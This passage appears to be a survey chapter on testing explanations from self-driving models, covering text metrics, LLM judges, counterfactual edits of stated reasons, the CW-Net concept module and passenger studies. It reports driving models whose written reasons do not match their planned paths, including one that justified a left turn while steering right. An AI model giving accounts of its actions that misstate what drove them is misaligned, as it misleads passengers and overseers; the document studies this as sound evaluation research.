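Echterhoff and colleagues' one-minute sequences are still about the longest in work on explaining driving decisions. Papers that mention memory or long horizons often aren't about explaining longer drives. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (Chen, Jia and Zhong, 2026) presents a driving model with a short-term memory, which compares two successive sets of camera images, and a long-term memory, which stores general lessons from other scenes. Neither stores what happened earlier in the same drive. *HorizonDrive* (2026) generates longer simulated driving videos but doesn't explain the driving.

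As of December 2026, no published work appears to provide any of the following:

- a dataset of drives lasting several minutes in which each important decision has a link to the earlier events that caused it
- a test with "why" questions about driving whose evidence lies more than a minute before the decision
- a driving model that keeps a readable record of the trip for several minutes and uses it to choose its path
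- a measure of whether an account of a drive mentions the right decisions and leaves out the rest.

*NARRATE*, with its 40-minute trips, comes nearest to the dataset but lacks the links between events.

Some long links might not require human annotation. Yan, Chen and colleagues used the tracked positions of cars to derive their order of arrival at junctions, without human labels. Software could handle speed limits similarly, using a map to find where a limit begins and the car's log to find where the driver kept to it minutes later. This would work only for causes that follow a known rule. A map does not record that a driver avoided a lane because of a sign, or hung back from a cyclist who had swerved a minute earlier.

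## Checking an explanation against the scene and against the car's decision

An explanation can cite a sign that doesn't exist, or a real pedestrian who had no effect on the car's path. A reviewer can detect the invented sign by looking at the images. To find out whether the pedestrian affected the path, the reviewer usually has to change something, such as the scene or the stated reason, and run the driving model again. Most published scores measure how closely the explanation matches a reference sentence written by a person or a labelling model, and involve neither check.

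### Comparing words with a reference

Researchers developed the scores BLEU and METEOR for machine translation and CIDEr for image captions. BLEU checks how many of the single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words in the generated sentence also occur in the reference. It combines the four shares *p* as

BLEU = (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · *p*₄)^(1/4),

with a deduction if the sentence is shorter than the reference.

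Suppose the reference is "the car slows down because a pedestrian is about to cross". The explanation "the car slows down because a lorry is about to cross" gives the wrong reason, but it scores 0.70 out of 1 because 10 of its 11 words match the reference, as do 8 of its 10 word pairs, 6 of its 9 triples and 4 of its 8 four-word sequences. "Braking for someone stepping off the kerb" gives the right reason but scores 0 because it shares only the word "the" with the reference.

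METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches, which would raise the second sentence's score a little. CIDEr gives more weight to rare phrases, so getting "pedestrian" wrong lowers the score more than getting "the car" wrong. The sentence about the lorry would still score far higher on both metrics.

*Alpamayo-R1* rejects all three scores as a way to judge its labels, because they measure surface similarity and don't capture cause and effect. They also don't take the images into account, so a model that repeats an annotator's mistake scores better than one that describes the street correctly.

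### Language models as judges

A language model used as a judge can recognise that two differently worded sentences give the same reason. But *Alpamayo-R1* warns that such judges hallucinate, particularly when they assess several steps of cause and effect. Judges also tend to favour longer answers and text that resembles their own, and the order of the answers in a side-by-side comparison can change the verdict.

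A judge can also lack the evidence it needs. The critic that rewards Alpamayo-R1's reasons during training receives images from a single moment, the end of the two-second window before the decision. These images can show a pedestrian near the kerb but give no direct evidence of whether they are walking or waiting. NVIDIA justifies using a critic by arguing that models are better at checking explanations than at writing them. That is plausible for a stop sign, which one image can show, but less so for a car that is slowing down.

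Developers usually check a judge by comparing it with people. Raw agreement rates, such as NVIDIA's 92%, don't allow for agreement by chance. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say*, also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *p* is the share of cases in which two raters agree and *c* is the share expected by chance. Four people and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 100 reasoning traces. Gemini agreed with the human majority on 78 of 90 traces about whether the description fitted the scene, and on 79 of 91 about whether the justification followed from the description. Both rates are 87%, but kappa was 0.68 for the descriptions and 0.52 for the justifications. The people often disagreed with each other too. Their average kappa for the descriptions was only 0.48, so no judge could have matched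 all of them.

Another check is to use two judges. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o to grade the reasoning of 13 models from 0 to 2. The two judges' average grades for each model had a correlation of 0.97, so the ranking hardly depends on which judge is used. The judges could still disagree about individual explanations, or share a bias that the comparison wouldn't reveal.

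### Telling causes from bystanders

*CausalDriveBench* also tests models without a judge, by asking yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about 850 street scenes from nuScenes. The answers depend on a classification of what is visible:

- An object is active if removing it over the last two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or direction.
- It is dormant if it has no effect now but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian standing beside the crossing.
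- It is a distractor if it has no plausible effect, like a car parked well out of the way.

Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the classifications, and people reviewed every scene and corrected 46% of them. About 90% of the corrections changed an object's status, most often from a cause to a distractor. A strong VLM can evidently mistake distractors for causes. The corrected labels are still human judgments, because nobody can rerun a past drive with an object removed to see what the driver would have done.

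The benchmark has 7,285 questions, and guessing would score 45.8%. The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason2, scored 70.6%, while Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA built on it, scored 36.9%. A score below guessing suggests that a model favors one particular answer or has trouble with the format, as well as being confused about causes. Chembu and colleagues marked an answer wrong if their software couldn't read it.

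Models that answered questions well did not plan better paths. The correlation between question scores and path errors was about −0.1, although 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Correct answers about what matters in a scene are therefore poor evidence of what determined a model's path.

### Editing the stated reason

Gabriel Manalu and colleagues at the Korean institute KAIST tested the link between reason and path directly. Their October 2026 paper, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, covers four models that write a reason before they plan. For each scene, the test has four steps:

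1. The model writes its own reason and plans a path.
2. The researchers replace the reason with an edited one. They keep the images, recent motion and random seed the same, and the model plans again.
3. They measure the distance between the two paths.
4. They repeat this with a harmless paraphrase of the original reason and subtract the result.

The last step is necessary because a model may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning intact. For an edit *T* in scene *s*, the effect is

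Δ(*T*, *s*) = *D*(path after *T*, original path) − *D*(path after paraphrase, original path),

where *D* is a distance such as the ADE. To provide a scale, the team also measured how far the path moves when the model's cameras go blank.

Suppose the car at the crossing writes "slow down for the pedestrian". Changing this to "the path is clear, keep the current speed" moves the path by 0.9 metres on average, and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.3 metres, so the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 3 metres, the changed meaning has 20% of that effect.

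The team used five edits. Two remove the content, either by deleting the text or by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three change the decision. A swap substitutes a decision sentence from another scene, a rewrite has a language model alter the decision (for example from "left" to "right"), and a negation uses a fixed template to contradict it. The table gives the average effect in metres after subtracting the effect of the paraphrase. The ORION results come from 799 scenes in DriveLM, and the others from 349 events in NVIDIA's public dataset.

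| Model | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo 1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to changed meaning. Across both datasets, deletion and filler had on average 15.65% of the blanking effect, compared with 3.26% for the three edits that changed the decision. These models seem to depend on having some text in the usual place, and much less on its content. Alpamayo 1 responded to rewrites but hardly to swaps or negations.

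Alpamayo 1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, which had 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking. Manalu and colleagues call the link between reason and path weak, but it looks less weak in metres, since the edits moved the end of the path by 1.6 to 2.1 metres on average. A sideways shift of that size could matter a great deal, but the measure combines sideways and forward movement. It also doesn't show whether the path changed to match the new text.

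A good model also should not follow every edit to the text. If the text says the road is clear but the images show a pedestrian, the safe response is to rely on the images. It can therefore be reassuring for safety when editing the text barely changes the car's path, even though this undermines the claim that the text explains the path.

Removing Alpamayo 1.5's reason moved the path only half a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did. A false reason can push the path away from the one the model would take from the images, but the model's own reason seems to add little to what it already gets from the images and motion. That reason may accurately describe a decision the model would have made without it.

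### Removing the object from the scene

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images. They identified the object that a model gave as its reason, marked its outline in every frame and removed it with an image-editing model. The editing model also had to remove shadows and reflections, since red light from a missing car's brake lamps would reveal that the car had been there. Five people rated three editing methods, and the team chose the one with the highest average, 4.61 out of 5. The final set covers 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

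After the removal, none of the new reasons mentioned the missing object, so the models were not simply listing likely causes. But the paths did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it was nudging right because of a stopped truck on the left. Without the truck, it wrote that it was nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same. The paper gives examples of such mismatches but no rate, so it is unclear how common they are.

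Removing an object can also miss a real cause. If either the pedestrian or the braking car ahead is enough to make the self-driving car slow down at the crossing, removing only the pedestrian would leave the path unchanged, even if the model had responded to both. To detect this, a tester would have to remove each separately and then both together.

### Left or right

The third test in the paper needs no edits. It uses scenes where the model's reason specifies a move to the left or right, and checks which side of the car's starting direction the planned path ends on.

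| Model | Stated side matched the path | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA's dataset | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo 1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the direction the Alpamayo models state is almost no help in predicting where the path goes. But the end of the path is an unreliable place to check for a nudge. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge within the lane as a temporary offset, and one that crosses the lane line as a brief move followed by a return to the original lane. A car that nudges left around a parked van may be back in the middle of its lane by the end of the path.

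The shape of the road matters even more. At 10 metres per second, a path of 6.4 seconds ends about 64 metres ahead. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, the road has by then moved sideways by

64² / (2 · 500) ≈ 4.1 metres.

A 1.9-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane can move at most 0.8 metres to either side without crossing a line. If it nudges left on a right-hand bend, its path still ends well to the right, so the test counts a contradiction. With roughly equal numbers of left and right bends, a model that carried out every nudge correctly could score about 50%. AutoVLA's endpoints were seven metres apart, which suggests that many of its statements were about turns, for which the endpoint is a reasonable measure.

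The Alpamayo models' low scores could therefore be due to unfaithful reasons or to an uninformative test. A fairer test would change "left" to "right" in the same scene and compare the two paths at the moment the car passes the obstacle, because the bend would affect both paths equally.

### What the released model had learned

The results for Alpamayo 1 depend on whether it received the reinforcement learning that *Alpamayo-R1* describes as the last stage of training. Manalu and colleagues say that the released model had only supervised training, and dedarrow, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, cites an NVIDIA FAQ that says the same. According to the update list for *Alpamayo 1*, NVIDIA published scripts for the reinforcement-learning stage in April 2026 so that others could run that stage themselves.

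The released weights therefore almost certainly did not go through the stage meant to align words and path, and the paper's consistency score of 0.85 does not apply to them. The user dedarrow reports that in the simulator AlpaSim, the model wrote that it would nudge left past a parked car while its path curved right, causing collisions. This is one user's account and gives no rate, but unlike the endpoint test, it describes the car's behavior beside the obstacle.

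NVIDIA says Alpamayo 1.5 did receive reinforcement learning. The model responds more consistently to changed meaning, which suggests that the extra stage strengthened the link between text and path. NVIDIA also moved Alpamayo 1.5 to a newer base model, Cosmos-Reason2, though Manalu and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as the only difference between the two models. Their comparison therefore can't show which change made the response more consistent.

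### A test that found no effect

*CausalDriveBench* (September 2026) includes a small experiment on Alpamayo 1.5 that seems to contradict these results. In the scene, a car accelerates straight ahead through a green light. Chembu and colleagues replaced the model's reason with five others: a pedestrian approaching the crossing, a light that had turned red and required the car to brake at once, and calls to accelerate, turn left and turn right. If the text controlled the path, the five paths should have spread apart.

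Alpamayo 1.5's plans stayed close together, even when the team hid the images, the car's recent motion, or both. OpenREAD, another driving model, began to follow the written reason when it had no images, and followed it more closely when it had no motion history either. The team concluded that Alpamayo 1.5 plans from images and motion and never from the reason.

Much of the disagreement with Manalu and colleagues could come from the design of the two tests:

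| | Manalu and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driving situations for Alpamayo 1.5 | 349, with three random seeds | 1 |
| Measure | Distance in metres, minus the effect of a paraphrase | Curves compared by eye |
| Images | The format NVIDIA trained the model on | nuScenes images from a 1.5-second span |

An average shift of about half a metre is easy to miss on a plot of a path tens of metres long. The average may also include many scenes with no shift and a few with a large one, and a green light on an open road would probably show no shift. The model normally receives images from the last 0.4 seconds, so the longer span may also have affected its behaviour.

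One result is hard to explain this way. When the images and motion history were both hidden, the injected text was the main scene-specific information left, but it had no visible effect. The model may not use its text, or the text may never have reached the part that plans the path. Manalu and colleagues checked for this kind of fault by feeding the model's own reason back through the route used for injected text. Chembu and colleagues describe no such check, and they present the experiment as an existence proof for a single scene. The larger study is better evidence that changed text can alter Alpamayo 1.5's path.

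In both studies, Alpamayo 1.5 planned nearly the same path without a reason as with one.

### Training with and without reasons

Another approach is to train several versions of a model, each with something left out. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, built a dataset of about 50,000 driving examples for this purpose. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons from detailed records of each scene and the human driver's future path. The team then trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter VLM with and without the reasons, the images, and text input giving the car's motion and route. The scores below are for three-second paths, and a perfect driving score is 100.

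| What the model had | Driving score | ADE | Paths with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, reasons | 92.56 | 0.33 m | 2.15% |
| Images, motion and route | 92.58 | 0.33 m | 2.55% |
| Motion and route only | 92.92 | 0.32 m | 2.45% |
| Images and reasons only | 54.56 | 2.26 m | 6.58% |

Leaving out either the reasons or the images made almost no difference. Song and colleagues propose the "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis", which holds that such models plan from the motion and route text and produce their reasoning as a by-product. This resembles the earlier example of a network that brakes when a dashboard light comes on.

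If a model with no images can match one with images on this test, then three seconds of driving are usually predictable from the car's recent motion, and reasons can improve the prediction only a little. In *Alpamayo-R1*, training with reasons reduced the path error most in difficult scenes and over six seconds. These findings can both be right, because reasons can only help where the car's recent motion isn't enough to predict its path.

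Comparing separately trained models can't show whether one particular model uses its own reasons. *More Than Meets the Eye* also tested a fixed model by replacing the decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The driving score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. A path can change without affecting the score, however, so measuring the distance between paths is more informative. Manalu and colleagues criticise the study for relying on comparisons between models and incorrectly say that it didn't edit the reasons of a fixed model.

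False motion data had a far larger effect. Song and colleagues added a sideways speed equal to 10% of the car's forward speed to the text input, without changing the images. The end of the planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice as far as the false speed alone would have carried the car. When they mirrored the recorded motion from left to right, the planned manoeuvre changed sides. In every case they inspected, the model's text still justified the original direction, so a passenger could have read a sensible reason for turning left while the car turned right.

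Reinforcement learning made the model better at using the motion and route text as a shortcut, rather than correcting the problem. Rewarding an untrained VLM for accurate paths and for writing out its reasoning raised its driving score from 31.50 to 77.84, but the same training without the motion and route text produced a score of only 27.84.

### Rewarding consistent reasoning

In July 2026, Foutter and colleagues tried to train directly for faithfulness. They first checked in 200 scenes whether reinforcement learning had improved the Alpamayo models' reasoning as well as their paths. Often the path improved, but the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

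Their own planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, and then plans a path. This gives five links to check:

1. The description fits the images.
2. The justification follows from the description.
3. The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The path also fits the justification.

Gemini labelled examples of each link as consistent or inconsistent, and the team trained a smaller VLM, Pinocchio, to predict these labels. On a separate test set its balanced accuracy was 87%. During reinforcement learning, the main part of the reward is

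*R* = −ADE + Σₖ log *c*(*k*),

where *c*(*k*) is the probability Pinocchio gives to link *k* being consistent. The logarithm makes a single broken link expensive. If *c* falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for one link, the reward drops by 2.2, as much as for 2.2 metres of additional path error.

The team trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany, again with Gemini as the judge.

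| What the training rewarded | ADE | Description fits images | Path fits justification | All five links hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 48.0% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 m | 51.7% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Similarity to expert reasoning, scored by a VLM | 4.28 m | 76.9% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's score | 4.32 m | 69.2% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

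Pinocchio raised the share of fully consistent answers by 18 percentage points compared with rewarding accurate paths alone. It also raised the path error by just under 4%, although the paper reports an increase of about 5%. The method that compared reasoning with an expert's described the scene better, and Pinocchio's own judgments are less reliable in that area. Even with the best method, nearly four in ten answers were not fully consistent.

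Some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases, because Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the final results. Consistent errors by Gemini would raise the score without improving the explanations. Human ratings of the finished planner's answers would be a better test.

The team also tested whether consistent reasoning helps in rare situations. They used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 German street scenes, and then to judge the responses. The planner trained with Pinocchio gave a suitable reason and a matching path in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is five scenes against three, a difference that could easily be chance, though the paper describes it as a 1.6-fold improvement. The clearer result is that both rates were low. None of the models was trained on AI-edited images, which may account for part of their difficulty.

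Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it. A model could pass all five checks while planning its path without using the text.

Rewarding agreement between reasons and ordinary driving may also hurt a model outside planning. Chembu and colleagues suggest that it makes the model worse at answering unusual causal questions. Alpamayo 1.5, trained with such a reward, scored 33.7 percentage points below its base model. OpenREAD, whose reward graded answers separately from paths, lost only 2.3 points. This remains a hypothesis, because the team compared three reward designs and did not retrain any model with a different one.

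None of these tests covers Alpamayo 2 Super, the larger model that followed. NVIDIA says it can output named manoeuvres such as "yield" alongside its path. This would make some mismatches easier to detect automatically.

### Testing an account of several minutes

All these tests deal with one decision at a time. In the earlier example of a three-minute drive, a sign announces a lane closure and the car changes lanes more than two minutes later. A system writes afterwards that the car moved over because of the sign.

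The factual parts are fairly easy to check if the account gives times. A program can confirm the lane change from the car's log, and a person or a VLM can look for the sign in the images from around 0:10. Whether the car changed lanes because of the sign needs a separate test, since both facts can be true without being connected.

Editing an explanation to see whether the car's decision changes works only if the driving model takes that text as input. A summary written after the drive can't have influenced the path, so editing it would reveal nothing about the decision. With a model that reads its own notes as it drives, a tester could delete a note about a road sign and see whether the car still changes lanes.

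For other models, the tester would have to remove the sign from the images and repeat the drive. At ten images a second, a sign in view for five seconds appears in 50 images per camera, and a lorry the car follows for two minutes appears in 1,200. Manalu and colleagues needed only 1,332 outlines for all 157 of Alpamayo 1.5's objects, and people still had to review and correct them.

The recorded video also becomes unusable once the car leaves its recorded path, because the cameras would have captured a different view from the new path. The test therefore needs a simulator that can render a realistic street for minutes. NVIDIA's tests of Alpamayo-R1 in AlpaSim used 20-second scenes.

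Distance in metres would no longer be a sensible measure. If the edited drive misses a green light and waits 30 seconds, a car that normally travels at 10 metres per second ends up about 300 metres behind, even if it makes all the same decisions. It would be better to repeat the drive many times and count how often the car changes lanes before the barriers come into view. Removing an irrelevant object, such as a parked car, could take the place of the paraphrase:

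effect of the sign = share of lane changes without the parked car − share of lane changes without the sign.

If the car changed lanes in 18 of 20 drives without the parked car and in 6 of 20 without the sign, the effect would be 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is good evidence that the sign mattered. If a driving model keeps no record of the sign, the two shares should be about equal.

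## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can accurately describe the scene and the car's decision and still not help the person who receives it. A safety driver may read it too late, misunderstand it, or learn nothing new from it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to test it on people, usually by giving one group the explanation and a similar group something else.

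### Why trust is a weak measure

Many studies ask people how much they trust the car, but more trust isn't always better. Omeiza and colleagues describe calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. People with too little trust avoid a car that would serve them well, and people with too much use it in conditions it can't handle. A trust rating alone doesn't show whether someone trusts the car too little or too much.

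A tester could stop a video just before the car reaches a pedestrian at a crossing, ask a viewer whether the car will brake, and mark the prediction right or wrong. If the car brakes in 10 of 20 videos, a viewer who trusts it completely will always answer yes and be right 10 times. An explanation can improve that score if it reveals when the car has failed to detect the pedestrian, but not if it only increases trust.

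For safety drivers, the most relevant measure is whether they take over at the right moments. The tester has to count unnecessary takeovers as well as necessary ones. These invented results show why:

| What the driver receives | Takes over when the car would fail | Takes over when the car would cope |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| A useful explanation | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
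| An explanation that only causes alarm | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The driver also has to take over in time. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 10 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s², and it covers another 10 metres if the driver takes a second to react. If a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the driver has one second to read the explanation.

### How CW-Net ties a decision to named concepts

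Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional tested how well people predict a car's behaviour using CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network). They published the results in *Nature* in September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes CW-Net as a module that fits into the middle of an existing planner and translates the planner's internal state into phrases such as "close to cyclist".

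Kenny and colleagues gave the technical details in their 2024 version of the paper. Motional's planner considers 146 candidate trajectories at a time. For each candidate *i*, it combines the trajectory and the scene into a list of numbers, *z*ᵢ. The original planner scores this list directly. CW-Net adds a concept classifier, *C*, before the scoring:

score(*i*) = *R*′(*C*(*z*ᵢ)).

*C* produces a value for each named concept, and *R*′ is a new scoring network that works from those values. One version of CW-Net had eight concepts and another had ten. The team left the earlier parts of the planner unchanged and trained only *C* and *R*′, with the loss

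*L* = ½ (*L*_concept + *L*_trajectory),

where *L*_concept measures errors in the concepts and *L*_trajectory penalises choosing a different trajectory from the original planner.

Nobody has to write explanations for this training, but every example needs concept labels. A program could derive some of these labels from recorded measurements, such as "close", which means that another vehicle is within three metres.

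In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of the paper's authors, calls the explanations causally faithful because the final stage chooses a trajectory using only the concepts. Kenny and colleagues also built a simpler version in which the classifier runs beside the original planner. They acknowledge that this version may be less faithful, because the planner doesn't use the concepts the system displays.

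An explanation can be causally faithful even when the concepts it names don't match what is on the street. In the 2024 tests, the classifier's average precision was 0.23, meaning that fewer than a quarter of the concepts it reported were present. The new scoring network still matched the original planner's choice about 95% of the time. Eight or ten accurate concepts would hardly be enough to pick one of 146 trajectories, so the concept values probably carry information that their names don't describe, as can happen in other concept bottlenecks.

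Kenny and colleagues argue that such errors can be useful. If the planner's internal state doesn't distinguish a red light from a green one, a display that confuses the two could help an engineer find the fault. But the added classifier can also make mistakes. The display would then be faithful to the modified planner but mislead the engineer about the original one.

Adding the module barely changed the driving in simulation. When following a lane, both planners avoided at-fault collisions in 90.9% of scenes, and their average position errors over five seconds differed by about two millimetres.

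### A cone, a cyclist and a backup brake

Motional ran CW-Net in a robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. The team chose an experimental planner partly because it was likely to do surprising things that needed explaining.

One of these was the stop that a driver blamed on a traffic cone, while CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle that did not exist. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone, which ruled out the driver's theory and gave the engineers a better one to investigate.

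In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the display showed a low value for the cyclist concept. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* explains that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not set up to receive this information. The planner was choosing unsafe trajectories, and a backup braking system was stopping the car.

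The clearest change in behaviour in the road tests was that the driver became more cautious around the cyclist after seeing the display, before investigators had found the full cause. Watching the car alone would have encouraged the driver to be less cautious, because it stopped correctly every time.

However, the low value was weaker evidence than it may have seemed, because the cyclist concept had an F1 score of 0.00 in the 2024 tests and was almost useless for telling whether a cyclist was present. The driver was right to be suspicious, but only the later analysis could show what had gone wrong.

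The track tests also don't show how often drivers would take over at the right time. Kenny and colleagues considered it impractical to repeat the tests with a large group, so they used online studies instead.

### What the online studies measured

In the 2024 study, 120 people watched videos of three track events: the cone, the cyclist and an unexpected stop near other vehicles. One group read CW-Net's explanations, while the other read only that the car had learned from expert human driving. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the safety driver's first, mistaken theory.

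After the team excluded one person who failed the attention checks, average agreement was 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them. Cohen's *d* expresses this gap relative to how much ratings varied within the groups:

*d* = (5.46 − 3.37) / *s* ≈ 1.58,

where *s* is the pooled standard deviation, about 1.3 points. By convention, 0.8 already counts as a large effect. The explanation helped most with the cyclist (1.39), followed by the cone (1.04) and the nearby vehicles (0.83).

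The baseline was weak because the other group's sentence contained no information about the event. Participants also judged a theory about a past event, which is a weaker test than predicting what the car will do next.

The team left a fourth event out of the results. The car had braked for no visible reason, and the study linked this to the "approaching stopped vehicle" concept. Further analysis showed that the cause was a failure in the part of the planner that generates candidate trajectories. The explanation had still produced a statistically significant effect in its favour. An explanation that names the wrong cause can therefore still lead people to reject another wrong theory. CW-Net's concepts affect the choice between candidates, so they can't by themselves explain why the planner had poor candidates to choose from.

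The 2026 paper includes tests of whether explanations improve people's predictions. According to The Rundown, one online study had nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. Another, with 99 participants after attention checks, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This comparison is fairer than the one in 2024 because both groups learned something about the car. The explanations improved people's predictions, including for surprising events in the 99-person study.

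A person was driving when Motional recorded the public-road videos for that study, so the study did not test whether someone in a self-driving car can read the display and take over in time. The project's drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities it showed. The project has tested CW-Net with only one type of planner in a limited set of scenarios, and nobody has shown that it reduces crashes.

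### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how passengers respond to wrong explanations. They made simulated driving videos of 10 to 30 seconds, with explanations both spoken and shown on the dashboard. The 232 participants each watched nine scenarios in three versions. The driving was identical in each version:

- **Correct:** "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
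- **Wrong reason:** "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- **Wrong action and reason:** "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

After each video, participants gave three ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on the car or take control. The table shows the averages for 24 scenarios. The team dropped three others because the car's driving turned out to be imperfect.

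| Response | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Participants thought the car drove worse when its explanation was wrong, although it drove exactly the same way. Their confidence in the car fell by about another half point when the error would have caused a crash if the car had acted on it.

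This reaction can be reasonable. If a car's explanation mentions a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing, the car's perception may be faulty. But some driving models plan nearly the same path whatever their stated reason, so a car can also give a wrong explanation while driving well. Passengers can't tell which is the case, and their comfort and decisions to take control don't show whether they judged the car correctly.

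The study also shows that a general trust questionnaire is not very sensitive. Overall trust in self-driving cars did not change significantly between the start and the end, even though two thirds of the explanations each participant received were wrong. Participants did, however, feel that they understood the cars' decisions less well.

The videos made errors easy to notice, because participants could see the road and watched three versions of each scene. On a real trip, a passenger may not be able to check whether an explanation is correct. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Cabitza and colleagues on another kind of AI system, which found that non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe what they were told. An undetected error causes a different kind of harm, because a passenger might feel comfortable when they shouldn't.

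Every version included an explanation, so the results show that correct explanations are better than wrong ones, but not whether an unreliable system should give explanations at all. The participants were also young, with an average age of 23.6, and faced no risk because they were choosing whether to take control of a car in a video.

### How much to say

Kaufman and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Koo and colleagues compared explanations of what the car was doing, why it was doing it, or both. Drivers performed more safely when they received both but preferred to hear only why, so a builder who relied on their preferences would have chosen the less safe version.

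In earlier work on AI driving coaches, Kaufman and colleagues found that information about both the action and the reason helped learners, but that too much information overwhelmed them. A short sentence may therefore suit a passenger better than CW-Net's list of concepts with percentages.

A builder also has to choose how specific an explanation should be. "Braking, someone is crossing the road" would have been correct in Kaufman's example even if the car had mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist. A vague explanation like this might spare passengers some worry, but it would hide the mistake from a safety driver. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) used a driving simulator and 39 participants to study how specific explanations should be when a car's detection is imperfect.

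In Kaufman's experiment, explanations that got both the action and the reason wrong lowered every rating more than explanations that got only the reason wrong. Software can check the action description against the planned path before the passenger hears it. If the system has no good evidence for a reason, it could describe only the action, though none of the three experiments shows how passengers would respond to that.

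### When to explain

People tend to agree that a near-crash needs an explanation but disagree about whether ordinary driving does. This suggests that a system should offer explanations unprompted only when something unusual happens, and otherwise wait until the passenger asks, so that commuters don't hear about every red light.

This rule would have failed in the cyclist test, because the car's stop looked normal. The useful information was the low value of a concept the driver expected to see. For safety drivers, a better trigger might be a mismatch between parts of the system, such as when perception detects a cyclist but the planner does not respond.

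Reading the display also takes time, so a tester should record when the driver starts to brake or steer, as well as whether the driver explains the event correctly.

Explanations that don't help with an immediate decision can wait until after the drive. The engineers learned most about the phantom stopped vehicle by removing the cone and trying again, which a driver can't do in traffic. After the drive, there is also time to examine the recording and correct a mistaken explanation. A useful test would be whether engineers given the explanations find the fault sooner, or predict the next failure more accurately, than colleagues who have only the car's data log.

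### No test of a whole trip

None of these experiments tested an account of a whole trip. Kaufman's participants watched 27 videos, each showing a separate event. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) came closer to everyday travel by simulating a morning and an evening commute on each of three days. Their participants watched videos of real driving from a passenger's viewpoint, but the study examined visualisations of the driving and included no written or spoken account of each trip.

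To test longer accounts, researchers could have two groups watch the same half-hour drive. One group would then read an account that links the important decisions to their causes, and the other would read the same events in order, without the causes. Both would then predict what the car does in 20 new situations, such as whether it brakes late when a parked van hides a crossing.

If the first group averaged 15 correct predictions and the second 11, the stated causes would have helped people understand how the car drives. Ratings of the two accounts could not show this, because readers might prefer the one with causes even if the causes were wrong. The test should also include a third group whose account gives believable but false causes. If that group felt as well informed as the first but predicted no better than the second, the results would distinguish a convincing account from a useful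 one.
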